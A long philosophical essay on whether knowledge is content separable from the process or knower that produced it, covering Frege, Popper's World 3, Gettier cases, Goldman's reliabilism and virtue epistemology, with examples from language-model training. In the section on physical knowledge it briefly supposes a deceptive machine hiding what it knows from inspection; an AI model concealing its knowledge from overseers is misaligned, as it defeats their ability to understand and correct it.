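# Knowledge as transferable content and the process that produces it

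## What is being separated: content, process and knower

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who can have it and how it comes about. People use the word "knowledge" both for the condition of an individual, as when a nurse knows the right dose of a drug, and for what a whole field has built up, as when a historian reviews the state of knowledge about a war. *How knowledge works* calls these personal and impersonal knowledge. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Some hold that knowledge is fundamentally a kind of content, such as a theory or a sentence, which people can write down, pass on and check regardless of who or what produced it. Others hold that knowledge exists only where a suitable process or ability has produced it or sustains it. The disagreement extends to trained AI models, which produce many true sentences by a process quite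 unlike human schooling.

The sentence "the Koraku-en garden is in Okayama" is true. Okayama is a city in western Japan, and *Introduction to Okayama Korakuen Garden*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT), places the garden behind Okayama Castle. This sentence could have five holders. A printed guidebook contains it. A man in a pub quiz, who has never heard of the garden, picks Okayama from a list of cities and at once feels sure of it. A visitor has walked from the castle to the garden gate. A reader who has never been to Japan believes the sentence because she trusts the guidebook where she found it. A language model outputs it when asked where the garden is.

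The language model is a real example. LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia of articles generated by language models, has two entries on this garden, *Korakuen Garden* and *Kōraku-en*. GPT-5-mini wrote both without access to outside documents. Both give Okayama as the location and 1687 as the date, but they differ on the designer. One lists Tsuda Nagatada together with the local lord, Ikeda Tsunamasa, while the other omits Tsuda and credits a Yamada Sōko with the inspiration. Two entries are far too few to measure how reliable the model is, but they show that a process can produce a true sentence and, a line or two later, answer roughly the same question differently from one entry to the next.

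The *content* is what someone claims or knows, considered apart from anyone who holds it. In all five cases, it is that the garden is in Okayama. The *producing process* is the perception, reasoning, learning or training by which a belief, text or answer came about. It differs in every case: an author's research and a print run, a guess from a list, a walk, an act of trust, a long computation. A *knower* is the person or system to which we attribute knowledge. "Holder" is a weaker word, since saying that a book holds a sentence does not imply that the book knows it.

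A language model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data, called weights, rather than from hand-written rules. A large model has billions of weights, which together determine how it turns an input text into an output. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The program then computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the word that actually came next. If the text runs "the Koraku-en garden is in Okayama" and the model gave "Okayama" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process over a very large body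 of text. Nobody enters the garden's location as a separate fact. Developers usually add a round of training by feedback, in which people, other models or automatic checks score whole answers and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. To produce an answer, the finished model picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

### The act of thinking and the thought

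"Thought" has the same two uses as "knowledge". It can mean something that goes on in one person's head at a particular time, or it can mean what the person is thinking, which somebody else may also think later. The German logician Gottlob Frege kept the two strictly apart in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918). He reserved the word "thought" for anything about which the question of truth can arise. A thought in this sense is what a declarative sentence expresses, even if it is false.

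For Frege, thinking is grasping a thought, judging is recognising it as true, and asserting is making that recognition known. The question "Is the Koraku-en garden in Okayama?" contains the same thought as the corresponding statement, and someone who asks it sincerely has grasped the thought without yet taking it to be true. Frege believed that science usually advances this way, with an investigator first grasping a thought that a question could express and recognising it as true only after inquiry. An actor who says "The Koraku-en garden is in Okayama" on stage expresses the thought without asserting it.

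Frege insists on the distinction because he thinks truth belongs to the content and could not belong to the act. In a fragment of 1897, which appears in English in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he compares the movement of molecules in a brain with an eddy in a river. Both simply happen, and he thinks it is as absurd to call the brain process true as it is to call the eddy true. He then goes on to a much stronger view, that thinking does not produce thoughts. On this view, thoughts have no place in space, are essentially timeless, and are already there for people to grasp. This leaves a difficulty, because the metaphor of grasping does not explain how a mind that exists in time gets hold of something timeless. But one can accept the distinction without the stronger view, by saying that the visitor and the reader share a content while denying that this content would exist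 had nobody ever thought it.

Frege also argued that explaining how someone came to believe something can never replace a proof of it, because error and superstition have psychological causes just as correct beliefs do. He granted that logical laws might have played a part in the mental process, but he did not think this possibility was enough where truth was at stake, because something other than logic might have played a part too.

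It is hard to decide when two people hold the same content. Some differences in wording don't change the thought, as with Frege's example of the German words for "horse", which range from neutral to poetic to contemptuous. The same words can also express different thoughts. Frege imagines two men who both speak of a Dr Gustav Lauben. One knows him as the only doctor who lives in a certain house, the other as the man born on a certain day in a certain town, and neither knows what the other does about him. Frege concludes that, as far as the name is concerned, the two men do not speak the same language, even though they refer to the same man. By that strict standard, the visitor, who knows Koraku-en as the garden she walked through, and the reader, who knows it as a garden described in a book, may not share a thought. Most of the debate about separating knowledge from its origin uses a looser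 standard, on which two people hold the same content if they say the same thing of the same object.

### Three claims that go under one name

The idea that knowledge is separable from its producing process runs together at least three claims.

*Content can exist without a knower.* Suppose the last copy of the guidebook is in a locked cellar and everyone who read it has died. If this claim is right, the book still has content about where a garden is, and that content is still true. Popper, in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, even calls such content knowledge.

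*Content can be judged without considering its origin.* One can check whether the garden is in Okayama by looking at a survey map or taking a train there, and the result will be the same whether the sentence came from an expert or from the man in the pub. The check settles whether the sentence is true, but not whether the man in the pub knew that it was.

*Content can change holders without loss.* A sentence obviously stays true when someone copies it, but it is disputed whether the receiver ends up with everything the giver had, including whatever made the giver's belief knowledge. Greco's *The Transmission of Knowledge* separates generating knowledge from transmitting existing knowledge. Its examples suggest that telling only sometimes transmits knowledge, even when the sentence reaches the hearer intact. When a teacher points to a map and tells his second-grade class that the United States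 is in North America, it is natural to say that he has passed on his knowledge and spared the children some of the work of finding out for themselves. When a used-car salesman tells a customer that a car has never been in an accident, he may know this, but the customer should still have some evidence of his honesty.

A person can hold one of these claims and reject another. An archivist might open a sealed box and find an unsigned letter that dates a treaty ten years earlier than any historian has proposed. She would say that the letter's claim was in the box for centuries while nobody alive held it. But because no other evidence bears on the date, she would not judge the claim's credibility until she knew who wrote the letter and when. She accepts that content can exist without a knower but denies that it can always be judged without its origin.

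A mathematics examiner may think a proof should be judged without regard to its origin. He marks scripts with the names removed and approves of this, since each line of a proof holds or fails whoever wrote it. But he does not think a student who has memorized the proof has what its discoverer had, because the student could not repair it if a line went missing. He therefore judges content without its origin, but denies that it passes from one person to another without loss.

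Another example is a navigator who learned the sea routes of her islands by ear from her grandmother. She is confident that she received all of the lore, and just as confident that if she dies without teaching it to anyone, it will no longer exist, even as something unknown. She believes that knowledge can be transferred without loss but denies that it can exist without a knower. A philosopher who thinks contents are timeless would reply that she has confused the end of the lore with the end of anyone's access to it.

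Each of the three claims can be coherent whether or not it is true, so an argument for one does little to support the others. For example, the success of anonymous marking is no evidence about whether learning something by heart gives the learner what its discoverer had.

### Truth, belief and justification

When we say that someone *knows* where the garden is, we are describing a knower, not merely claiming that a true sentence about the garden exists. The usual starting point for explaining this is a three-part analysis, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026). A person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. Philosophers call this the traditional analysis, a label the entry describes as something of a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled the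 analysis out were mainly its twentieth-century critics.

The truth condition is the least controversial. Nobody can know that 84 is prime, because it is not. A claim can be true even if nobody is able to find out that it is. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads.

Belief here means outright belief, which is having settled a question, not just thinking an answer likely. The best-known challenge to this condition is Colin Radford's 1966 case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a quiz on English history, Albert answers that Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the other answers right too, which suggests that he once learned these facts and never lost them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that he does believe it, tacitly, and others that he is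 too unsure to know it. If Radford is right, a lack of belief would not by itself rule out knowledge. This matters for the guidebook and the language model, because it is hard to see how a book could have settled a question, and philosophers dispute whether a model can.

The standard reason for requiring justification as well as true belief is to rule out luck. Suppose William flips a coin, feels certain on no basis that it will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where a lawyer's tricks lead a jury to a verdict that happens to be right. A belief can be justified in this technical sense even if no one has ever *given* a justification for it. Most people know that five plus five is ten, though they could not defend that belief. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Some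 think it depends wholly on the believer's own mental states, while process reliabilists think it depends on whether the process that produced the belief mostly yields true ones.

Some philosophers think "know" also has a weak sense that requires only true belief. In John Hawthorne's example, a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. She seems to want only a count of those who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Most philosophers who accept this weak sense also accept a stronger one, and the rival theories of knowledge are accounts of the stronger one.

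Almost all epistemologists agree that the three conditions together are not enough, even for the stronger sense. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a counterexample around 770. Travellers looking for water on a hot day see a mirage and take it for water. When they reach the spot, there happens to be water under a rock. Their belief was true and they apparently had a good reason for it, but they seem not to have known. The fault lies somewhere in how they formed the belief, since the water under the rock played no part in it.

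### Having good grounds and using them

"Justified" is ambiguous. *Propositional* justification is having good reason to believe something, while *doxastic* justification is holding the belief in an appropriate way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores all of it. When a black cat crosses the street, she concludes out of superstition that the neighbourhood is dangerous. She has good reason to believe this, but that reason is not why she believes it. *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (Melis 2018) roughly describes propositional justification as a property of propositions and doxastic justification as a property of beliefs.

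This distinction does not exactly match the one between content and process, because a proposition has propositional justification *for someone*, given the reasons that person has. The visitor's walk gives her grounds that the man in the pub lacks, although the proposition is the same. So even propositional justification involves a potential knower.

The common view connects the two notions by holding that a belief is doxastically justified if the believer has good reasons and bases the belief on them. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri argues that this is false. In his example, two jurors in a murder trial both know that the defendant had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several witnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both infer from these facts that he is guilty. One sees that the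 facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely, while the other accepts that they do because of a tea-leaf reading. Both jurors have good reasons and base their beliefs on them, but only the first juror's belief is doxastically justified.

A defender of the formula can reply that the tea leaves have become an additional, bad reason, and can require that the belief rest on the good reasons alone. Turri's second case meets this requirement. Two basketball fans know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude from these premises alone that the Spurs will win. One applies the ordinary rule of inference. The other follows a rule that allows him to infer anything from any two premises. His belief is not justified, even though his premises and conclusion are faultless and his argument, written out as premises and a conclusion, would be identical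 to the first fan's.

That seems to me the strongest of these examples, because it leaves little besides the process that could make the difference. *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* (2015) challenges the assumption behind the formula, that a justified belief must rest on an appropriate reason, and Turri himself allows exceptions, such as a person's belief that she exists.

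His own proposal reverses the usual order of explanation. He suggests that a proposition is justified for someone because that person has at least one way of coming to believe it that would result in a justified belief. If he is right, we cannot establish that someone has good grounds for a claim just by comparing the evidence with the claim, because having good grounds also depends on what the person is able to do with that evidence.

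## The view that knowledge exists without a knower

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, held that scientific knowledge needs no knower. He set out this view in a lecture published in 1968, telling his audience that he would not try to convince them, only to challenge and if possible provoke them. He divided what exists into three worlds, which philosophers now usually call World 1, World 2 and World 3. World 1 contains physical objects, such as the paper and ink of a guidebook. World 2 contains states of mind and dispositions to act, such as a reader's belief that the garden is in Okayama. World 3 contains the objective contents of thought, such as theories, problems, arguments and what is in books.

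World 3 resembles Frege's realm of timeless thoughts, but people make it and it changes. It contains false theories and unsolved problems as well as truths. Most opponents, as Popper describes them, agree that theories and books exist, but think these merely express someone's state of mind and serve to produce similar states in others. On their view, World 3 is part of World 2.

Popper illustrates the difference with two statements about the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. "Kant influenced Brouwer's thought" is partly about what went on in Brouwer's head, while "Brouwer's thoughts are incompatible with Russell's" is only about the contents of their thoughts, because incompatibility is a logical relation. Popper distinguishes personal from impersonal knowledge in the same way, and he counts scientific knowledge as impersonal.

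Popper defends three main theses. The first is that traditional epistemology, from Locke to Russell, is irrelevant to scientific knowledge because it studies belief. The second is that epistemologists should instead study problems, theories and arguments. The third is that we can learn a great deal about how scientists think by studying these contents, but little about the contents by studying how scientists think. In support, he points out that scientists often neither believe their theories nor claim to know them. A scientist tries to understand a theory, looks for alternatives, derives it from another theory or proposes a test, and she can criticise it without doubting it.

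These theses are about scientific knowledge. Popper says that a logician who studies "a knows that p" can escape his criticism entirely by making clear that he is not offering a theory of scientific knowledge. So one could accept everything Popper says about science and still think that a person's knowledge depends on the process that produced it, for example that a nurse knows the right dose only because of how she came to believe it.

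### Webs, nests and theories

Popper compares theories to the structures that animals make. A biologist who studies wasps can ask how they build a nest. She can also ask about the nest itself, including the chemistry of its material, its geometry, how it suits its surroundings and how its properties affect the wasps' later behaviour. Popper thinks questions about the nest are more fundamental, because they presuppose only that an animal somehow produced it, whereas nobody would ask how wasps build nests if there were no nests to explain. He thinks questions about a theory are likewise more fundamental than questions about the thinking that led to it.

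Popper considers the objection that studying how people produce theories is more scientific because it looks for causes. He agrees that human behaviour causes theories to exist, but replies that scientists ordinarily start with an effect that needs explaining and then look for its cause.

A nest plausibly reveals a lot about its builder, but sometimes a product does not show which process produced it. The two basketball fans in the previous section reasoned by different rules, one valid and one absurd, yet their arguments look the same on paper. A reader could not tell from the written arguments alone which fan had a justified belief. Popper could answer that this difference does not matter to science, but that would be a claim about what is worth studying. It would not show that the difference is irrelevant to whether a fan knows.

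Products can also have properties that their makers never intended, which is what Popper means when he calls World 3 largely autonomous. His main example is the sequence of natural numbers, which he regards as a human construction, although nobody decided that some of the numbers would be prime. Once the sequence exists, there are facts about primes to discover, and some are hard to establish. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, had no proof when Popper gave his lecture, and mathematicians could not make it true or false by agreeing on an answer.

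The autonomy is only partial, because new problems lead people to new constructions. Popper summarises the cycle as P1 → TT → EE → P2. Someone starts from a problem (P1), proposes a tentative theory (TT) and eliminates errors from it through discussion or experiment (EE). This creates a new problem (P2) that nobody planned.

This is a good argument against the view that mathematics is whatever mathematicians happen to think, but a weaker one for knowledge without a knower. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it was true before anyone proposed it, but that does not mean anyone or anything already knew it.

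### What the library experiments prove

Popper's standard argument for World 3 is a pair of thought experiments. In one, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, and everything people have learned about them, but libraries and the human capacity to learn from them survive. Popper thinks civilisation would get going again after much suffering. In the other, the catastrophe destroys the libraries as well, which makes the capacity to learn from books useless. He thinks civilisation would then not re-emerge for many millennia.

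The two cases differ only in whether the libraries survive, so libraries matter to recovery. But Popper's opponents can accept this. They regard books as tools for producing states of mind in readers, and people recover faster with such tools. A surviving store of seeds would also speed up recovery, but this would not show that seeds belong to a separate world.

A defender of Popper can strengthen the argument by changing the books. If microfilm copies had replaced every volume before the catastrophe, the survivors could recover in much the same way, though the physical objects would be different. If the replacements had been volumes of random letters with the same amount of paper and ink, the libraries would be no help. So an explanation of the recovery has to mention the books' content. The thought experiments do not settle whether that content is anything more than what the books would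 lead suitable readers to think, which is where Popper and his opponents disagree.

Popper also leaves out the case in which the libraries survive but nobody can learn from them. He varies whether the libraries survive but assumes throughout that people can learn from them. If nobody could, civilisation would presumably take about as long to return as if the books had burned. His reasoning therefore supports the importance of readers as well as libraries.

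The capacity to learn from books also depends on earlier learning, because people have to learn to read and to understand the language a book is in. Popper's first experiment supposes a catastrophe that destroys "all our subjective learning", but survivors who had lost every word of their language could do nothing with a textbook on metallurgy. The experiment works only if much of their learning survives. Popper might reply that survivors could eventually decipher the books from scratch, but they would still need the capacity to learn from books, even if they acquired it that way.

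The experiments support the view that knowledge is independent of *particular* knowers, since strangers can recover what the engineers knew about the machines after those engineers have died or forgotten everything. They do not support independence from every process, because strangers can recover the knowledge only by reading and learning.

### Tables that nobody reads

Popper argues that a book can contain knowledge even if it has no author and no reader. Many people feel that a book is only paper with black spots on it until someone understands it. Popper replies that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left, and a bird's nest is still a bird's nest even if no bird ever lived in it. He then describes a computer that calculates and prints tables of logarithms, perhaps to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive copies, but people find them too cumbersome to use, and nobody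 ever looks at many of the figures. Each figure still expresses a mathematical theorem, and Popper says that each contains objective knowledge. The entry for 2, for instance, would begin 0.30102999, which means that 10 raised to roughly that power is 2.

This example goes further than the libraries, because nobody had the figure in mind even when the computer produced it. For Popper, something is a book only because somebody could in principle understand it, even if nobody ever does. Some other civilised species might find the tables and decipher them after humanity dies out.

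Popper compares this possibility to a nesting box in his garden. For some years the birds seemed not to notice it. Then some blue tits inspected it carefully and started to build, but soon gave up. He argues that whether the box was adequate was an objective question, regardless of whether any bird ever used it.

The comparison also shows that Popper still relies on possible knowers to explain what belongs to World 3, even though it needs no actual knower. A box that suits blue tits would not suit an eagle, so whether a box is adequate depends on the kind of bird. In the same way, a table is decipherable by creatures with certain abilities.

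"Can be deciphered" is also a very permissive test. For example, XQZ is a meaningless string, but moving its letters forward by 5, 10 and 20 places in the alphabet, with A following Z, gives CAT. Moving them by 6, 24 and 7 places gives DOG. Such a key exists for any string of letters and any message of the same length, so if any key is allowed, every string contains every message of its length. Popper therefore needs some way to distinguish marks that carry content from marks that a decoder has read content into.

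Another objection is that the tables contain information, not knowledge. An unread figure may be true, but nobody believes it, so on the traditional analysis nobody knows it. Popper does not require objective knowledge to be true. He says that books contain it, "true or false, useful or useless". Rahman, Redmond and Clerbout, in *Objective Knowledge and the not Dispensability of Epistemic Subjects*, think that knowledge without a knower looks like a contradiction in terms, because knowing is an act and an act needs an agent. They add that Frege took truth, not knowledge, to be independent of knowers. They argue that Popper, by treating truths that nobody may ever reach as objective knowledge, commits himself to the awkward idea of knowledge that might be inaccessible to any knower.

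Popper replies that it is of no interest whether he is entitled to call the figures "knowledge". This is a fair reply if he is claiming only that content can exist without a knower. It is less satisfying as a defence of his advice to epistemologists, because they wanted to know, among other things, how knowledge differs from a lucky guess, and the two can have the same content.

Popper has a way of telling better theories from worse ones. Before any test, he prefers theories with more content, which makes them easier to test. After testing, he says, the evaluation depends entirely on how a theory has stood up to severe and ingenious tests. A theory's origin doesn't affect its standing, since he welcomes any source of inspiration and considers none particularly reliable. But its standing still depends on part of its history, namely the tests people have carried out.

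### Whether World 3 can do without critics

Philosophers continued to debate World 3 for decades. L. Jonathan Cohen's *Some Comments on Third World Epistemology* appeared in 1980. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) argues that Popper never reconciled the autonomy of knowledge with the creative role of the person who criticises it. On Popper's own account, knowledge grows because people find errors in theories, so removing the subject from knowledge would undermine the activity that makes it grow.

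However, one of Popper's supporting theses is that objective knowledge grows through interaction between people and World 3, and he never says that World 3 grows by itself. He criticises Hegel for making individuals mere instruments of a spirit that does the creating, and insists on a give-and-take between a person and his work. He can therefore say that theories need critics to improve but can exist without them. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it makes "epistemology without a knowing subject" a misleading title, since he defines epistemology as the theory of how knowledge grows.

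Rahman and colleagues press the point by arguing that nobody could test an argument in World 2, if that is merely subjective, or in World 3, where there is nobody to do it. They solve this by keeping the knower but treating the knower's identity as irrelevant. They use dialogical logic, in which a proponent defends a claim against an opponent according to fixed rules. Suppose the proponent claims "if A and B, then A". To attack this, the opponent has to grant "A and B". The proponent asks for the first half, the opponent must state A, and the proponent then repeats A and wins.

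A particular proponent, Karl, might win an argument because his opponent plays badly. But the proponent here has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the opponent does, and anybody could follow it. For Rahman and colleagues, objectivity comes from this difference between a particular knower and an arbitrary one. Their proposal is closer to Popper's than their criticism suggests, because he also requires that somebody, no matter who, could grasp the content. Unlike Popper, they treat an argument as something that agents do.

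Another objection is that contradictions in World 3 would make its growth impossible. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so if World 3 contains contradictory theories and everything that follows from them, it already contains every possible statement. *Mackie on Popper and Popper in reply*, a post to a mailing list, defends Popper by saying that admitting contradictions makes every statement logically permissible but doesn't bring any specific theory into existence. That seems right if a theory enters World 3 only when someone formulates it. But Popper also says that World 3 includes theories that nobody has produced or ever will, and it is hard to see how this defence could cover those. He would do better to say that only the part people have formulated and tested grows.

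### When a physical thing contains knowledge

If a table can contain knowledge that nobody has, there should be something about the table that makes this so. Alex Flint looks for it in physics in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on an online forum for AI safety research. He asks what would make it true that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system. His reason for asking is practical. If his robot vacuum cleaner had built up a sophisticated model of human psychology, he would want to find that out by looking inside it, because a deceptive machine might hide what it knew.

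One simple answer is that the region comes to resemble its surroundings, as a paper map resembles a coast. But a map stored in a computer as zeros and ones does not look like a coast at all. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the opening post of Flint's series, carries a discussion of this and of a better candidate, *mutual information*. For two things X and Y,

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

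where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes. It takes three yes-or-no questions to find it, so the uncertainty is three bits. If a computer's memory records the exact box, someone who reads the memory needs no further questions, and the mutual information is three bits. If the memory records only whether the object is in the left four boxes or the right four, two questions remain and the mutual information is one bit.

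This measure works however the computer stores the location, but it applies to far too many things. Light reflected from nearby objects strikes a rock and alters electrons at its surface, so the rock gains much information about its surroundings. Restricting the measure to systems with stable digital states, such as computer memories, excludes the rock but not a video camera that records constantly. The camera would then accumulate much more knowledge than a person, although the person is far better at building models and acting on them. One commenter accepts that the rock has knowledge. Flint replies that he is looking for something both informative and ready for use in action. A vacuum cleaner that only stored videos of people would worry him less than one with a model of how they think.

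Perhaps, then, knowledge is whatever makes effective action possible. Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* tests this idea with go-karts. One kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plans its turn. If we froze the world as this kart entered a right-hand bend and swapped the bend for a left-hand one, the kart would drive worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start, because it would already have partly committed to turning right. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap makes no difference to it. Flint suggests measuring accumulated knowledge by how much such swaps worsen performance. The measure also gives a sensible result for a simple kart that stores all its sensor readings on a hard drive. This kart has plenty of mutual information with the track, but it drives no worse after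 the swap, so by this measure it has not accumulated knowledge.

The proposal fails when a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone can use it. Nobody's actions ever depend on the map, yet Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board. The commenter Charlie Steiner suggests that we call the map knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to agents in their environment. This is close to Popper's possibility of being understood, and it likewise implies that we can't tell whether the map is knowledge from its atoms alone, without some account of who might read it.

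Another commenter, Chris Leong, thinks we can say what a physical thing represents only relative to an interpretative frame, but that we could look for the simplest frame that works. This would help with XQZ. The key that produces CAT contains one arbitrary choice for each letter of the message, so all the content comes from the key. With a map, by contrast, a few conventions about scale and direction let a sailor read off thousands of positions. Flint still wants to know what separates an alien artefact that explains the structure of the universe from an ordinary rock or a random string. He says complexity isn't enough, since a random string is also complex but gives its finder no power over the world. He offers no definition that he considers satisfactory.

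In *Finding Our Way*, a conversation with Sam Harris, the physicist David Deutsch defines knowledge as information that tends to stay physically instantiated. For example, a scientist throws away most of the speculations she writes down, but the one that is genuine knowledge survives because she publishes it and others study it. The same information can exist in brains, on paper or in a computer. Deutsch says that the sequence of bases in a gene is knowledge too, which he links to Popper's idea that knowledge needs no knowing subject. Molnar (2021), in a thesis at the Central European University, develops this into a "replicator theory", in which knowledge helps to cause its own copying while most variants of it do not. The comparison with variants excludes things that are merely durable, such as rocks. A rock may last for a billion years, but so would a rock with its grains arranged slightly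 differently, whereas many random changes to a working gene would make it less likely to survive.

Molnar accepts that on this theory knowledge need not be true, justified or believed, which has some odd consequences. People often copy a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to pass it on, and they might copy it less if the threat were slightly different. Deutsch could say that the letter embodies knowledge of how to make people copy letters. But the letter does not state that knowledge, so its persistence does not show that what it does state is knowledge.

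Popper's tables also seem to be a problem for the theory. If nobody ever uses the 48th decimal place of a logarithm, a wrong digit there will survive as well as the right one. Being correct does nothing to keep the digit in existence, so the correct digit does not seem to be knowledge in Deutsch's sense, although it plainly is in Popper's. Deutsch might locate the knowledge in the program that computed the table, which people keep because it gets logarithms right. He would then be counting the program as knowledge and the unread digit only as its output.

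## The view that knowledge depends on how a belief was produced

Popper's printed tables give the 48th decimal place of the logarithm of 2 whether or not anybody looks it up. Someone who guesses that digit has a one in ten chance of being right. If he is right and feels sure of it, he believes the same thing as a mathematician who has calculated the digit, but most philosophers would say that only the mathematician knows it. Many of them conclude that knowing something depends on how a person came to believe it, or on what keeps them believing it, as well as on what they believe.

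### Being right by luck

The guesser has no reason for his belief, so the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief already explains why he does not know. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases that it does not explain. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he does not seem to know it, because his reasons all concern Jones and the facts that make it true concern Smith. Dharmottara's travellers, who took a mirage for water and then found water under a rock, were lucky in much the same way.

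People can also have good reasons and not use them, like Ingrid, who ignored her evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous. This can happen even when the reasons are conclusive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Arthur justifiably believes two things that together entail a third, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. Goldman had already made the general point in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He added that justifiably believing that the premises entail the conclusion would not help, because the person might never put these beliefs together.

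Goldman even describes an unjustified belief that could not have been false. In his example, Humperdink has been studying logic with Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches him that any statement consisting of at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink then comes across a statement with 40 alternatives, one of which is "I exist". Anyone who believes this statement is right, since every believer exists. But Humperdink doesn't notice this, and believes the statement only because of Fraud's rule. Goldman concludes that his belief is unjustified. If that is correct, we cannot find out whether a belief is justified by examining its content, because even a belief whose content guarantees its truth can be unjustified.

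Goldman thinks the principles he rejects all fail because they do not mention what causes a belief. He uses "cause" broadly, to include what sustains a belief as well as what started it. This allows for someone who first believed her son was innocent because she wanted him to be, but now believes it because she has seen the evidence.

### Goldman's theory of reliable processes

Goldman proposes that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning roughly its tendency to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, whereas wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. Justification and reliability both come in degrees. A man who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away is more justified in believing that he has seen one than a man who glimpses it at a great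 distance, and people make fewer mistakes at 30 yards. Goldman does not say exactly how reliable a process has to be, but he says that it need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

He wants to explain justification without presupposing it, so he states the theory in terms like "belief", "truth" and "cause" and avoids terms like "good grounds", which would need the same kind of explanation.

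For Goldman, a process is a procedure that turns certain inputs into beliefs. Some processes, such as inference and memory, have beliefs among their inputs. We cannot expect these to produce true beliefs when the inputs are false, so Goldman asks only that they be *conditionally reliable*, which means that a sufficient proportion of their outputs are true when their inputs are true. His theory then consists of two principles, together with a clause saying that no other beliefs are justified:

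- *Base principle.* If a belief results immediately from a reliable process that has no beliefs among its inputs, it is justified.
- *Recursive principle.* If a belief results immediately from a conditionally reliable process that does have beliefs among its inputs, and those beliefs are themselves justified, it is justified.

Suppose that a visitor to Koraku-en sees that the garden is just behind a castle, remembers that the castle is in Okayama, and infers that the garden is in Okayama too. Her inference is conditionally reliable, so her conclusion is justified if both premises are. She has just seen the garden's position relative to the castle, but her belief about where the castle is comes from memory, so its justification depends on how she first acquired it. Her conclusion is justified if she read it in a good atlas years ago, but not if she guessed it as a child and has remembered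 the guess ever since, even though her reasoning today could be exactly the same in both cases.

This dependence on the past is why Goldman calls his theory *historical*. A theory he calls "terminal-phase reliabilism" would consider only the last step in forming a belief. It would count the visitor who guessed as justified, because she reasoned well from the beliefs she had. Goldman admits that this verdict is tempting, but he thinks this kind of justification has less to do with knowledge, which requires the belief's whole history to be sound.

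Goldman also names Popper as a recent philosopher with a historical epistemology, although Popper was not trying to explain justification. Popper is concerned with a theory's history of tests, which anyone can carry out, whereas Goldman is concerned with the history of a belief in one person's mind. With some hesitation, Goldman even restricts the process to events inside the believer's nervous system. The research behind a guidebook is then not part of the process by which a reader comes to believe what the guidebook says.

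### Knowledge as success through competence

Goldman's theory does not by itself explain why Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's case. Asking the president of a company is normally a reliable way to find out whom it will hire, and Smith's reasoning was valid. Goldman accepts that knowledge requires more than justified true belief, and virtue epistemologists try to say what else it requires. They use "virtue" for any intellectual excellence, including ordinary abilities such as good eyesight and memory.

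In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it shows the archer's skill. A shot can be both and still succeed by luck, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa therefore calls a shot *apt* only if it is accurate because it is adroit. Similarly, he thinks a person knows something, at least in a basic sense, if her belief is true because of her competence. John Greco defends a similar view in *Achieving Knowledge*, where he describes knowledge as a kind of success from ability.

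Smith's conclusion resembles the arrow that met two gusts. He competently formed a false belief about who would get the job, and what he happened to have in his own pocket made his conclusion true. So although his conclusion is true and he formed it competently, it isn't true because of his competence.

The virtue view also helps with a case that Goldman raises. Suppose it is a law of nature that people believe they are in a certain brain state when, and only when, they are in it. A surgeon puts a patient into this state, and the patient suddenly believes that he is in it. Such beliefs are always true, but Goldman says that this one is not justified. He uses the case to argue that a belief can be unjustified even if holding it guarantees its truth. But the case also seems to be a problem for his own theory, because the process that leads from the brain state to the belief never produces a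 false belief. A virtue epistemologist can say that the belief does not come from any ability of the patient's.

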